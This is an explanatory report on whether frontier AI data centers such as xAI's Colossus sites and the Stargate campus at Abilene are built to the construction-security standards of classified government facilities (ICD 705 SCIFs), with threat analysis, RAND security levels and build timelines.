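# Whether fast-built AI data centers follow classified-facility construction practices

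## Frontier AI data centers and the threat during construction

A frontier AI data center is one that can train or run AI models at or near the current state of the art. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks these sites through satellite images and building permits, counts neighboring buildings as one AI data center if they run chips specialized for AI and share a hardware owner or facility operator. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the largest use as much power as a small city, and companies take them from empty land to operation in under two years.

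The campus in Abilene, Texas, is a useful example because so much about it is public. It belongs to Stargate, an infrastructure project whose investors include OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank. According to Epoch AI, the campus has 824 megawatts of power for computing equipment, the computing capacity of about a million Nvidia H100 chips, and a capital cost of $31 billion so far. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimates that building a site of this kind takes a few thousand workers and around two years.

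The US government handles one class of intelligence only inside Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities (SCIFs). A federal directive governs a SCIF's walls, builders and materials, and an official must approve the space before use. Companies build AI data centers mostly outside these rules. Whether that is a mistake depends first on what a data center holds and who enters it during construction.

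### What the site contains

Most of the money goes into the data halls, which hold rows of racks filled with accelerators, chips that speed up AI calculations. The most common type, the graphics processing unit (GPU), breaks a large problem into small pieces and works on them at the same time, as IBM's *What is an AI data center?* explains. Fortune (2026) reported that each GPU costs between $25,000 and $40,000, and that the packed racks are so heavy that they stand on concrete slabs instead of the raised floors of older cloud data centers. OpenAI told the magazine that the fiber-optic cable at Abilene could circle the Earth 16 times. When two of the Abilene buildings were running, Epoch put the capital cost at $7.8 billion, including $5.4 billion for computing hardware. The remaining $2.4 billion covered land, building shells, electrical and cooling plant, and construction labor.

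Power and cooling equipment takes up much of the rest of the site. The existing grid often cannot supply enough power for a campus this large, so developers look for land near power plants or, as at Abilene, put one on the site. Transformers and switchgear bring the supply down to a voltage the racks can use. Nearly all of that electricity turns into heat, which liquid carries from the chips to outdoor chillers or cooling towers. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and data centers, estimates as a rule of thumb that cooling accounts for 60 to 80 percent of the electricity that does not go to computing.

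Software runs all of this. Building-management systems adjust the pumps, chillers and power equipment, while a separate management network lets engineers restart servers, assign work to them and update their firmware, the low-level software built into the hardware. A break-in on the management network can spread across a whole cluster, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026). Building controls have also been attacked. WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (2026), a law firm's briefing for data center developers, describes an October 2026 incident in which attackers got into refrigeration controllers at hundreds of French supermarkets. They raised the temperature until the affected stores had to throw out stock.

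### What an adversary would want

The obvious target for theft is the model weights, the numbers learned in training, because whoever copies them can run the model. RAND, a US research organization, limited its study *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) to them because they are the product of everything expensive about developing a frontier model: the computing (thousands of GPU-years for GPT-4, by RAND's estimate), the training data, and the improvements engineers made. A thief gets the result without paying for that development. Running the copy takes only the model's architecture, which RAND considered harder to protect than the weights, and enough chips to answer queries. RAND then put the cost of running it below half a cent per thousand tokens, or roughly 750 words. The developer's safeguards may not survive the theft. Stolen weights carry risks like those of openly published ones, but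 potentially without any of the mitigations, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

During a long training run, engineers save checkpoints so they can restart after a failure. Each checkpoint is a portable copy of the model at that point, so copies exist well before the model is finished.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) found that training methods are spread across source code, documents, experimental systems and people's heads, rather than held in a single file. It noted that a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of them. Much of this knowledge is in the AI company's offices, so a hardened data center would protect only part of it.

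A saboteur could do damage without stealing anything. Corrupting the training data or tampering with a checkpoint could spoil a model without its owner noticing, and stopping the training run would leave billions of dollars of hardware idle. The Foundation for American Innovation adds that operators may hesitate to shut down a cluster and investigate because lost computing time is so expensive.

The data center itself is also a target. US export controls restrict sales of the most advanced chips, and essential infrastructure can take years to obtain. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) cites these constraints in arguing that security should be built in from the start. In March 2026, drones hit two Amazon Web Services facilities in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. Construction security would have done little against drones,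 but the strikes show that data centers have become wartime targets. An adversary planning for war might prefer to disable one covertly.

### Who builds and runs one

A developer finds the land, obtains permits and power, and arranges financing. It hires a general contractor, who runs the site and divides the work among electricians, pipefitters, steelworkers and other trades, often through several layers of subcontractors. Suppliers deliver the chips, transformers, chillers and control equipment. When the building is ready, an operator runs it, and an AI company trains its models or serves its customers on the machines inside.

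Some of the assembly happens away from the building site, where the site's guards don't see it. ASHRAE's *Integrated Design Principles* describes how firms called rack integrators mount the servers, fit the liquid cooling, load the firmware and ship tested racks ready to connect.

One company can fill several of these roles. Meta, for example, is building its Prometheus data center in New Albany, Ohio, for its own use. TechSpot reported an Epoch estimate that construction costs there had reached $18 billion. Such an owner can decide what goes into the walls, write security terms into the general contract, reject a supplier and post its own guards from the first day. It still depends on subcontractors it may never meet, but it has direct authority over the project.

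A leased site puts more companies between the AI company and the builders. At Abilene, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them, and Epoch warns that the owner of the chips is not necessarily the owner or operator of the facility. The AI company has the most to lose from a stolen model, yet it may have no contract with the firm building the site. If it signs its lease late, it inherits whatever the developer has already built. It can ask for protection through the lease, but the landlord must then pass those requirements to the contractor, who must pass them to the subcontractors. WilmerHale advises developers to settle these security obligations by contract during planning, before they buy equipment. The Foundation for American Innovation limited its study to sites with one owner and one tenant, reasoning that other arrangements multiply the security problems.

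Outsiders can rarely trace the whole chain of companies behind a data center. Epoch's database lists a likely user for 71 of its 96 sites but a construction company for only 6. That gap may reflect what Epoch set out to record as much as what companies disclose.

### What access during construction offers

The simplest thing an adversary can gain during construction is knowledge of the layout. Part of the layout is already public. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how analysts identify cooling equipment from the air, read the permits that companies must file, and sometimes use thermal images from drones. The interior is not public, but people who work from the drawings learn where the cables run, where the alarms are and which rooms the owner considers sensitive. This knowledge stays useful for years because the layout rarely changes.

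Someone with access could also leave an implant, which is a device or alteration hidden in the building or its equipment for spying or sabotage. RAND cites press reports that US spy agencies had plans in 2011 to place millions of physical and digital implants, though not specifically in data centers. Equipment may also be altered before it reaches the site, at a factory, a warehouse or an integrator's workshop. WilmerHale therefore tells developers to trace where power, cooling, control, security and network systems originate, including who writes and updates their firmware.

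An adversary might bribe or pressure a construction worker, or place its own person on the crew. RAND's interviewees disagreed about many things but broadly agreed that insiders are a significant danger. They were thinking mainly of an AI company's own employees, but an electrician with months of access to an unfinished data hall is effectively an insider too.

A data center is harder to protect from intruders during construction than after it is finished. At a finished site, guards admit only people on a list, doors log each entry, and staff can search for devices that were not there the week before. During construction, thousands of people have a good reason to be on site, crews change as each trade finishes, some doors and alarms are not yet installed, and unfamiliar crates arrive all day. Workers then close up the walls and ceilings, so finding an alteration that took minutes to make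 may require demolition. The owner also has the least reason to pay for guards at this stage, because there is no model in the building to steal yet.

Construction and operation can also overlap. In March 2026, two buildings at Abilene were operating while Epoch's analysts still saw light construction work at the fifth and no chillers yet at the sixth. On a campus like that, building crews work near running computing equipment for months.

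None of this would be enough by itself to steal the weights. A hidden device would be one step in a longer operation, and encryption, isolated networks and monitoring could still defeat it. An adversary who can get in remotely may not target the building at all. RAND's experts gave fairly similar estimates for ordinary hacking, but their estimates varied widely for physical intrusion, supply-chain attacks and recruitment, the routes that matter most during construction.

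The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights by any route as of December 2025, although RAND had earlier counted at least one leak of a leading model. But many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of top-tier state attacks they knew about had never become public. The lack of confirmed public thefts is therefore only weak evidence of safety, though it is not evidence of an attack either.

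### RAND's five security levels

How much of this an owner should worry about depends on the attacker. RAND's 2024 study defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each based on the most capable operation a system should withstand. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | The attacker it aims to stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, including hobbyist hackers and untargeted mass attacks |
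| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic, moderate-effort attempts |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders, such as disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies |
| SL5 | The few top-priority operations of the world's most capable states |

RAND describes a system at any of the first four security levels as one that can "likely" thwart its attackers, but it is more cautious about SL5, where a system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of them. The experts also disagreed most about the upper levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold against everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

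The scale dates from 2024, so parts of it may be out of date. RAND judged SL5 impossible to achieve at the time and wrote that reaching it would require, among many other things, rethinking how data centers are built. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first draft of what that would involve. Attackers have changed too. WilmerHale notes that AI tools now extend what less sophisticated groups can do, and a group that belonged at a lower level in 2024 may now belong at a higher one. The levels also cover only the theft of weights, so Brass-Gershovich and colleagues had to build a parallel scale for training methods. Neither scale covers sabotage.

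Outsiders can mostly only guess where companies stand on the scale. In an undated talk, *Security*, Thiergart estimated that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4, but stressed that none of this was public. *Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence* (Lee, 2025), a report for the think tank New America, found that policymakers had mostly treated AI data centers like ordinary ones for security purposes. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which drew on consultations with more than 20 leaders and experts, concluded that AI labs face state threats that no company can handle alone. Several of its authors work for Irregular, a firm that sells security assessments to those labs, but the conclusion fits RAND's view that SL5 would probably need help from the national security community.

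RAND's measures for SL5 include protection equivalent to what the US government requires for the Top Secret intelligence it keeps in SCIFs. For a building, that means a specification for the finished space, control over the people and materials that go into it, and approval by an official who did not build it. Are the companies building frontier AI data centers adopting these practices, and should they, given the money and months required?

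## What classified-facility construction requires

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, issued Intelligence Community Directive 705 (ICD 705), *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities*, in May 2010. The directive sets the same physical and technical requirements for all such facilities (SCIFs), so that one agency can use a room another has approved without repeating the approval process. Most of the detail is in two lower-level documents. ODNI's *Physical and Technical Security Standards for Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010) sets out the principles and each official's duties. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2021) gives the measurements for walls, locks, ducts and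 alarms.

The 2021 edition of the specifications, version 1.5.1, changed only a chapter on allied officers who work in American SCIFs, so the construction rules date from version 1.5 of March 2020. *Leasing SCIF Space* (Stolley, Griffin and Gilmore, 2025) tells landlords that ODNI overhauled ICD 705 in 2025 and that SCIFs now need radio-frequency shielding in their walls, ceilings and doors.

Later sources do not support this. Brown, Ramirez and Bonham (2026), three designers at the engineering firm AECOM, still referred to version 1.5.1 in their talk *Concept to Clearance*. They described a January 2025 memo in which ODNI ordered a review of all SCIFs by the end of 2025 and any upgrades by the end of 2028. The property firm Cushman & Wakefield reports in *ICD 705 POA&M Rescission* that the National Counterintelligence and Security Center withdrew the requirement for upgrade plans in May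 2026. Cushman & Wakefield adds that version 1.5.1 remains in force and that a revision is coming.

### Before construction

An Accrediting Official has to sponsor a SCIF project before a company can start planning it. That official normally comes from the agency whose work the room will house. According to Brown and colleagues, the project team then assesses the risks, starts the Construction Security Plan, fills in a pre-construction checklist and a TEMPEST checklist, and gets the concept approved before asking contractors to bid.

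The Construction Security Plan describes how the team will protect the building during construction. It covers neighboring spaces, control of drawings, the purchase and storage of materials, workers, and site security. The Site Security Manager writes the plan, and the Accrediting Official must approve it before anyone awards a construction contract. The Accrediting Official also approves the final design before work starts. An AI company that leases a half-built data center has missed all of these steps.

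The rules also apply to designers. ODNI forbids sending or posting plans identified as a SCIF's over unprotected systems or the internet without encryption. Design firms may need secure servers and staff with a particular citizenship or residence status, and they must hold their subconsultants to the same terms. Brown and colleagues list the cost to small firms as a difficulty. They also advise designers to put every security requirement in the drawings, so that contractors can build from them instead of interpreting the directive.

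The Site Security Manager is responsible for security from design to handover. On a small project, this can be an extra duty for someone already on site; on a large one, the Accrediting Official can make it a full-time job. The manager inspects the work periodically, makes sure someone controls site access, and reports any violation of the plan within three business days. *Creating SCIFs That Secure and Inspire*, an article from the Society of American Military Engineers, recommends bringing the manager into design meetings instead of waiting for formal reviews.

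### During construction in the United States

Inside the United States, a SCIF must be designed and built by US companies using "US persons", which includes citizens, permanent residents and some refugees. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center prefers citizens. The Accrediting Official can accept other workers if the Construction Security Plan records how the team will reduce the risk. Neither document generally requires a security clearance to build a new SCIF. However, anyone who enters a working SCIF to renovate it needs a clearance or a cleared escort, and only US citizens working for US companies may install and test the alarms.

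Every site must control who enters, but the plan determines how. The specifications suggest identity checks, random searches, physical barriers, vehicle inspections, and signs listing prohibited items such as cameras. Renovating a SCIF also requires barriers that keep construction workers away from the operating area and block their view of it. The same rule would suit a data center campus like Abilene, where some buildings were running while crews were still working on others.

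The US construction chapter has no general rules for buying, shipping or storing materials. The Construction Security Plan has a heading for these activities, so the Accrediting Official can ask for controls where the risk seems to justify them. On an ordinary domestic project, a contractor may be able to buy wallboard from its usual supplier.

The chapter also doesn't set a fixed point at which work must stop for an inspection before the walls are closed, but in practice some checks have to happen by then. One type of reinforced wall has a metal mesh that the builder welds, screws or clips to the studs every six inches, and the team must record the fastening method on the Fixed Facility Checklist, the form that describes the finished room. Once the wallboard is up, nobody can check the fastenings without taking it down. A careful Site Security Manager therefore schedules an inspection beforehand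 and writes it into the plan.

### Rules that apply only abroad

The measures people most often associate with classified construction apply mainly to projects outside the United States. Builders there may hide listening devices in the structure, as Soviet builders did at the US embassy in Moscow.

| Measure | Inside the United States | Abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Builders | US companies and US persons, with approved exceptions | US citizens and firms, with approved exceptions |
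| Clearances for finish work | No general requirement | Secret or Top Secret, depending on the country |
| Guards | Cleared guards only if the Accrediting Official decides the threat warrants them | Always required |
| Construction surveillance technicians | Not required | Required unless cleared contractors do the work |
| Materials | Controls set by the Construction Security Plan | Detailed rules for purchase, transport and storage |
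| Layers of security around the SCIF | Optional | Required |

Construction surveillance technicians hold Top Secret clearances and are trained in surveillance and the building trades. They screen people and deliveries and watch uncleared workers for attempts to plant a device. In countries with a high technical threat, they start when work begins on the areas next to the SCIF. ODNI requires them only abroad, but the specifications describe their duties in the chapter that covers all fixed SCIFs, which may be why people assume every project has them.

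Cleared American guards control the gates, screen uncleared workers and vehicles, and make random checks of the site. Local guards may search people and bags, but a cleared American has to supervise them. Uncleared workers give the Site Security Manager their personal details and fingerprints, as far as local law allows. The crew needs clearances for finish work, which includes closing up walls, sealing wallboard and painting. A worker could most easily hide something permanently at this stage.

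The rules allow some of a SCIF's building materials to be chosen at random, so a saboteur who tampers with part of a shipment cannot know whether it will be used there. In countries with a low or medium technical threat, cleared US citizens may randomly select up to 35 percent of a project's general building materials for the SCIF. The limit is 25 percent where the threat is higher, and the team may exceed either limit only if it can inspect each item.

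The team can't properly inspect some materials on site, so it normally buys these from US suppliers and ships them under constant escort or in tamper-evident containers. If the escort loses sight of a shipment, the team has to treat it as compromised and may not use it in the SCIF. Materials that pass stay in a locked storage area controlled by cleared Americans until the builders need them.

These rules depend on where the room is. A data center in Texas may contain cooling and electrical equipment from several countries, but a SCIF next door would not automatically have to follow the overseas rules for materials. An AI company might still adopt those rules, but it would be unfair to say that a US data center falls short of classified practice because it lacks surveillance technicians, since a SCIF in Virginia would not need them either.

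### The finished space

A SCIF's perimeter includes its walls, floor and ceiling, along with its doors, windows and every opening for a duct, pipe or cable. The builder must attach the walls to the true floor and true ceiling, not to a raised floor or false ceiling that an intruder could crawl past. The construction must also ensure that a break-in would leave visible damage.

How strong the walls must be depends on how classified material will be stored. In closed storage, staff lock all of it in approved safes, while in open storage they can leave it out. Open storage is closer to a data hall, where the servers hold the information all the time. The basic wall in the specifications has three layers of wallboard on studs, with sound insulation and sealed edges. Open storage also requires metal mesh or plywood unless another layer of security surrounds the room.

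A fenced compound with controlled gates can count as an extra layer of security if the Accrediting Official agrees. Concrete, brick or cinderblock walls can replace the suggested wall designs if they are strong enough. Many data centers already have fences and solid outer walls, so the walls may be the easiest part of the specification for them to meet.

The National Counterintelligence and Security Center tells designers to keep openings in a SCIF to a minimum, seal around them, and bring in electrical power at a single point where possible. A vent or duct opening larger than 96 square inches (a square just under 10 inches on each side) needs steel bars or a grille. The builder can leave these out if the opening is less than six inches across in one direction, or if fixed metal baffles divide it into gaps that narrow. Where bars or baffles are necessary, the builder must also include an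 inspection hatch. Pipes and cables that serve other parts of the building may not pass through the SCIF without approval.

A SCIF has one main door, with an approved combination lock. Other doors need alarms, and emergency exits stay alarmed around the clock. If nobody at the entrance can recognize each person by sight, an automated system has to check any two of a badge, a PIN, and a physical trait such as a fingerprint. The system must let in no more than one unauthorized person in 10,000.

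Rooms where people discuss secrets also need soundproofing. The normal rating is Sound Transmission Class 45, at which a listener outside can faintly hear loud speech but cannot understand it. Rooms with amplified speech, such as conference centers, need a rating of 50. These ratings guard against accidental overhearing and, according to the specifications, are not meant to stop someone with listening equipment.

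When the SCIF is empty, motion sensors and door switches with 24 hours of backup power protect it. Responders must arrive within 15 minutes of an alarm for closed storage, or for open storage inside another layer of security. For open storage without that layer, the limit is five minutes. Someone with access to the SCIF then has to search the room and find out what set off the alarm.

### TEMPEST measures

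Computers, cables and power lines give off faint signals that can reveal what the equipment is processing. A specialist called the Certified TEMPEST Technical Authority reviews the plans and recommends what protection, if any, the SCIF needs. The options include metal foil in the walls, filters on the power supply, grounding, and nonconducting sections that stop signals from traveling out along metal pipes. Designers may also keep equipment that handles unencrypted secrets apart from other equipment and cables.

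The specifications do not require shielding in every SCIF. Security staff can search and control an area around the SCIF, and the need for shielding depends partly on whether the signals are already weak enough at the edge of that area. A large campus might therefore need less shielding than an office that shares a wall with another tenant, although the specialist has to judge that. ODNI wants this settled during design because adding shielding later costs much more.

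The documents cause confusion. *SCIF and Radio Frequency Secured Facility Design*, an engineering article from *In Compliance*, describes growing uncertainty in the industry over SCIF performance requirements. Designers work from the ICD 705 specifications and a National Security Agency document on shielding, NSA 94-106. In November 2024, the chair of an industry working group on physical security told a government advisory committee that no government-wide policy existed for applying ICD 705 and TEMPEST, according to the committee's report (NISPPAC, 2024).

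### Testing and accreditation

Before the room can open, the team has to show that its soundproofing, motion sensors, and door switches work. For the sound test, testers close all the doors, place a loudspeaker six feet from a wall, and measure the sound at several points along the perimeter. The Accrediting Official can also approve a sound test without instruments. To check the motion sensors, someone takes four steps at one step per second, pauses, and repeats this from different directions around the room. At least three of every four attempts must set off the alarm. Each door switch must trigger before the door opens by more than its own thickness.

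The Accrediting Official then reviews the completed checklist and the construction records. In Brown and colleagues' sequence, interim accreditation, testing, and the installation of computers and furniture come before a last review and final accreditation. A facility cannot begin operating without accreditation, according to NAVFAC (2022), slides from the US Navy's engineering command. Inspectors later check that it still complies. Since March 2022, some accreditations have also had an expiry date, according to *What's different in ICS 705-02, released in early 2022*, a post by Adamo Security, which builds SCIFs.

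The Accrediting Official can approve an alternative to the wall or duct in the specifications if it gives at least equal protection. This written approval is called a "mitigation". Some items, such as the combination lock, must still be models that have passed particular tests. If the team can neither meet a standard nor find an equal alternative, it needs a waiver from the head of the intelligence agency or a deputy acting for them, and other agencies then no longer have to accept the room. Officials also need a waiver to demand more than the standard.

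Spangler and Adler, in *Imperatives for Meeting Risk Management and Efficiencies Goals for Industry Classified Facilities*, argue that agencies rarely use this flexibility well. Both have worked in security and related technical fields for more than 40 years and now advise government or industry. They found that officials tend to treat ICD 705 as a checklist instead of weighing the threats at each site, which leaves some rooms with too much protection and others with too little. They estimate the unnecessary expense at hundreds of millions of dollars or more but give no calculation. Their criticism is relevant to data centers because two projects could both follow ICD 705 and end up with quite different buildings, depending on who approves them.

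### A three-part test

A data center follows classified-facility construction practice only if it has all three of the following:

- **A building specification.** Before construction, the owner sets written requirements for all six sides of the protected space, its openings, its alarms and its signal leakage.
- **A controlled building process.** A named person carries out a security plan that covers the drawings, the workers, the deliveries and access to the site.
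- **Independent accreditation.** Someone outside the companies that own, build and use the site approves the plan, inspects the result, and can refuse to let it open.

The comparison should use the rules for SCIFs inside the United States and accept other methods that protect the space equally well. The third part needs some adjustment for a private data center, because a company cannot obtain SCIF accreditation without a government sponsor, however good its building is. An outside assessor could fill the accreditor's role if the company gave it the authority to stop the project. An audit after completion would be too late, because nobody independent would have approved the plan or seen inside the walls during construction.

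The Accrediting Official is not fully independent, because the official's agency usually wants the room. But the builder does not choose or pay the official, and bad work would put the agency's own secrets at risk. The company being assessed would pay a commercial assessor, so the assessor's independence would depend heavily on the contract.

A company might build an accredited room (a SCIF) for government work in one corner of a large, otherwise ordinary data center. Only that room meets the standard, so if the company keeps its most valuable model weights on servers elsewhere in the building, the SCIF doesn't protect them. A claim that a data center "has a SCIF" is therefore useful only if it is clear which machines are inside it.

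A site with strong guards but unvetted builders fails if the guards are its only control. Guards can check badges and search bags, but they do not decide which subcontractor gets the drawings or where a crate is stored before it reaches the site. US rules do not require a clearance for every electrician on a new SCIF, so a site could pass with uncleared workers if it met the rules on who may do the work and an independent official approved a plan covering the remaining risks. Good guards may also count as an extra layer of security for the finished building.

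A building with the right walls but no accreditation also fails, even if every measurement is correct. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center warns that manufacturers' claims about ready-made SCIFs "may not be accurate". An inspector can measure a finished wall but may have no way to tell who built it or what is behind the wallboard.

The company could still try to have such a building accredited later, and its chances would depend on its records. The specifications cover a similar case, rooms that the government built for other secret programs. The Accrediting Official can approve such a room as a SCIF if its construction documents are complete and correct, but may refuse if they are missing. Abroad, a team expanding a SCIF into uncontrolled space must strip that space out as far as possible before rebuilding it. The US construction chapter has no such rule, so an owner could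 convert an existing data hall without tearing it down, though it might never be sure that nobody had left something inside the old walls.

### Why data halls fit the rules badly

Size alone does not prevent a data center from being built as a SCIF. *Navigating the New Era of SCIF Construction*, an article in the trade magazine Area Development, describes SCIFs as small as a shipping container and as large as a whole building. Most support office work, though some house manufacturing or hardware assembly. The sound requirements should also cause little trouble, because the specifications relax them for rooms where nobody discusses classified information.

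Classified-facility rules are hard to apply to a data hall because so much power, water and air has to pass through its perimeter. A hall that releases 100 megawatts of heat into water, warming the water by 10 degrees Celsius, needs about 2.4 metric tons of water every second. At three meters per second, that flow requires pipes with a total cross-section of about 0.8 square meters in each direction, roughly 13 times the size at which an air duct in a SCIF needs bars. The duct rule does not apply directly to a pipe full of water, but the comparison gives an idea of how much a data hall differs from the rooms the rules were written for.

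Air-cooled equipment needs large openings too. The specifications allow them if the builder adds bars or baffles, but these restrict airflow, and each one needs an inspection hatch. The advice to bring in power at a single point conflicts with normal data center design, which uses separate power routes so that one failure does not stop the machines. Every metal pipe and cable might also carry signals out of the building. For an office, a specialist can recommend a few filters and some nonconducting pipe. The same approach in a large data hall would require much larger equipment at many more points.

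An Accrediting Official could approve alternatives for each of these problems. Until officials agree on standard solutions, a company that wanted to follow the existing rules would have to negotiate each alternative separately during construction.

ICD 705 was designed to protect secrets and keep out intruders. An AI company also has to worry about someone shutting down its machines, which the rules were not designed to prevent. The transformers and chillers usually stand outside the data hall, beyond the perimeter that a SCIF inspector would check, so a saboteur could stop a fully accredited hall without going inside.

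## How Colossus, Stargate and classified cloud sites were built

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, built the first phase of its Colossus data center inside an empty factory in Memphis, Tennessee, in about four months. The Stargate partners started on bare land at Abilene and needed well over a year to get their first building running. Amazon and Microsoft, meanwhile, have built data centers for secret and top-secret government work under intelligence-community rules. Those classified sites show what private companies have already managed to get accredited.

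### Colossus 1

On September 2, 2024, Musk announced that xAI had brought a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips online that weekend, 122 days "from start to finish", as Fortune (2024) reported. That implies a start in early May. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*, a timeline based on satellite images, filings and company statements, dates the start of work to April 24, with a new road on the site. That is 131 days before Musk's post, so the company's figure is close.

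The date xAI took over the property is less clear. Fortune wrote that the company selected Memphis only in June, but Epoch's timeline shows work starting several weeks earlier. June may be when the choice became public.

xAI did not have to put up a building during the 122 days because it moved into a vacant factory that had belonged to the appliance maker Electrolux. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for its public share offering, acknowledges the reuse of the factory shell. It still compares the 122 days with an industry benchmark of about two years for a 100-megawatt data center on undeveloped land. The comparison favors xAI because a project on undeveloped land also has to construct the building.

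The work inside the factory was fast. Training began 19 days after the first rack arrived, according to an account in IT-Online. Epoch estimates that a quarter of the cluster was running by August 11, so xAI may have started training on part of it weeks before Musk's announcement.

xAI's *Our gigafactory of compute* adds that the company "doubled it in 92 days" to 200,000 chips. This claim is harder to match with the dates. The two phases add up to 214 days, but xAI's own timeline counts 276 days from groundbreaking to full scale in February 2025. Either xAI paused for two months between the phases or the 92 days cover only part of the work. Epoch also dates the 200,000 chips to February 2025.

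Crews worked at Colossus, at least from time to time, for 17 months after the first cluster went online. xAI added about 30,000 newer chips in July 2025, connected a third substation, and replaced its air-cooled chillers with cooling towers. Epoch's images show construction next to the towers in October 2025 and the last of the old chillers disconnected or gone by February 2026. Much of this work was in the yards outside, so many of the workers may have had no reason to enter the data hall.

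xAI writes that it took the project "into our own hands". IT-Online credits xAI and Nvidia with building both the facility and the supercomputer. The server maker Supermicro also helped, according to Kennedy, in *Inside the 100K GPU xAI Colossus Cluster*. Lockwood, who keeps public notes on the machine and its suppliers, leaves open what part Supermicro or Dell played in the construction. These are all equipment companies. The general contractor, electricians and pipefitters, who had the most access to the building itself, are harder to identify.

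SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026, and SpaceX's AI business, SpaceXAI, now owns the chips. Anthropic, a rival AI developer, agreed in May 2026 to use all of Colossus 1's computing capacity, more than 300 megawatts, and was probably using the site by June. Anthropic can still ask for better locks, guards and network controls, but xAI had converted the factory almost two years before the deal.

### Colossus 2

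Colossus 2, also in Memphis, combines an existing building with new ones. SpaceX reports that it brought the first cluster there online in 91 days and a second of similar size in 64. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* dates the start of land clearing to February 28, 2025, and matches the first cluster to a satellite image from October 19, 233 days later, though the cluster may have come online some weeks before that image. Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed* reports that the site took six months to reach 200 megawatts. By either timeline, SpaceX's 91 days must start well after land clearing, perhaps when crews began fitting out the building.

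By the time a fast installation begins, the owner has already chosen the site, the walls and at least some of the contractors. A Site Security Manager who started on the first of those 91 days would therefore have missed the decisions that the SCIF rules control first.

Epoch estimates that by mid-June 2026 Colossus 2 had 946 megawatts of computing equipment and had cost $35.8 billion. It lists SpaceXAI, Anthropic and the coding-tool company Cursor as the users. The roof of the third building was half finished at that point, and Epoch expects the building to be complete in February 2027.

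The project has kept growing since. In November, Musk announced two more sites in neighboring Southaven, Mississippi, both due by the end of the year, according to ServerNews' *Spam и Gun Range* (2026). The Nashville Focal's *Musk's Colossus 2 AI Data Center Now Drawing Power From TVA Grid* (2026) reported on December 1 that the campus had connected to the Tennessee Valley Authority, the region's federally owned power utility. Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2026) counted 3.6 gigawatts of SpaceX data centers under construction across several sites in *Elon Is Doing It Again*. Protecting construction on that scale would require a team of security managers, each with a plan for a different site.

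### Stargate at Abilene

Crusoe, a data center developer, is building the Abilene campus through a $15 billion joint venture with Blue Owl Capital and Primary Digital Infrastructure, according to Converge Digest. The site is on the Lancium Clean Campus. Under the original plan, Oracle would lease the site and sublease it to Microsoft for OpenAI to use, according to Data Center Dynamics. Microsoft is no longer part of the arrangement.

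Crews began clearing land for the first two buildings at the end of May 2024, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*. Crusoe started on six more in March 2025, before either of the first two was ready. Oracle began delivering racks of Nvidia chips, some of the most valuable equipment on the site, in June 2025, while the first building was still under construction. Work to fit it out for its tenant was not due to finish until September.

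Crusoe (2025) announced on September 30 that the first phase was "up and running". Epoch's analysts think that only Building 1 was fully operating by then, because a satellite image from a few days earlier showed trucks and construction equipment still at Building 2. They estimate full operation in late December for Building 2 and around May 2026 for Buildings 3 and 4.

On September 10, 2026, Oracle told investors that it had delivered six of the eight buildings, but gave no date for the other two. Epoch estimates that those two, which hold a quarter of the campus's capacity, began operating around November 1, based on how long Building 3 took to get from a similar stage to operation. The campus may therefore be complete. Crusoe had originally aimed to finish by mid-2026.

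For about a year, OpenAI had computing capacity at Abilene while builders worked on other parts of the campus. There is no public information on whether Crusoe and Oracle used barriers and escorts to keep builders away from the operating areas, as the SCIF rules require during renovations.

Converge Digest reported a forecast of nearly 5,000 workers at the peak of construction in Abilene. Crusoe later thanked 7,000 electricians, construction professionals and tradespeople who "come to Abilene every day", according to W.Media's *Crusoe tops off final AI data center in Abilene, Texas*. US employers must check that everyone they hire may legally work in the country. This requirement is looser than the rule for SCIFs because it allows employers to hire people on temporary work visas, who are generally not "US persons".

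The table compares the first phases at the three sites, using Epoch's dates for when work began and when operation started. The date for Colossus 2 is the latest likely one.

| Phase | First work on site | In operation | Days between | Company's figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1, first 100,000 chips | April 24, 2024 | September 2, 2024 | 131 | 122 days |
| Colossus 2, first cluster | February 28, 2025 | October 19, 2025 | 233 | 91 days |
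| Abilene, Building 1 | May 31, 2024 | September 26, 2025 | 483 | – |

Construction at Abilene will continue next to the Stargate buildings. OpenAI and Oracle had planned to expand the campus, but Microsoft took over the expansion (O'Brien, 2026, *Microsoft is picking up a Texas data center project OpenAI didn’t want*). Nvidia and Meta had reportedly shown interest before Microsoft acquired it, according to Epoch AI's *Crusoe Abilene Expansion*. Epoch projects 672 megawatts there by late 2027.

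The tenant can change at any point in a project like this, so security requirements that come from the tenant are unreliable. If OpenAI had written a strict specification for the expansion, Microsoft would have had no duty to follow it. Only the developer is certain to be involved from the beginning, but it would have to pay for protection that its eventual tenant might not want.

### Later Stargate campuses

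Stargate has seven US locations with more than 9 gigawatts planned in total, according to Epoch AI. Three are in Texas, including Abilene, and there is one each in New Mexico, Wisconsin, Michigan and Ohio.

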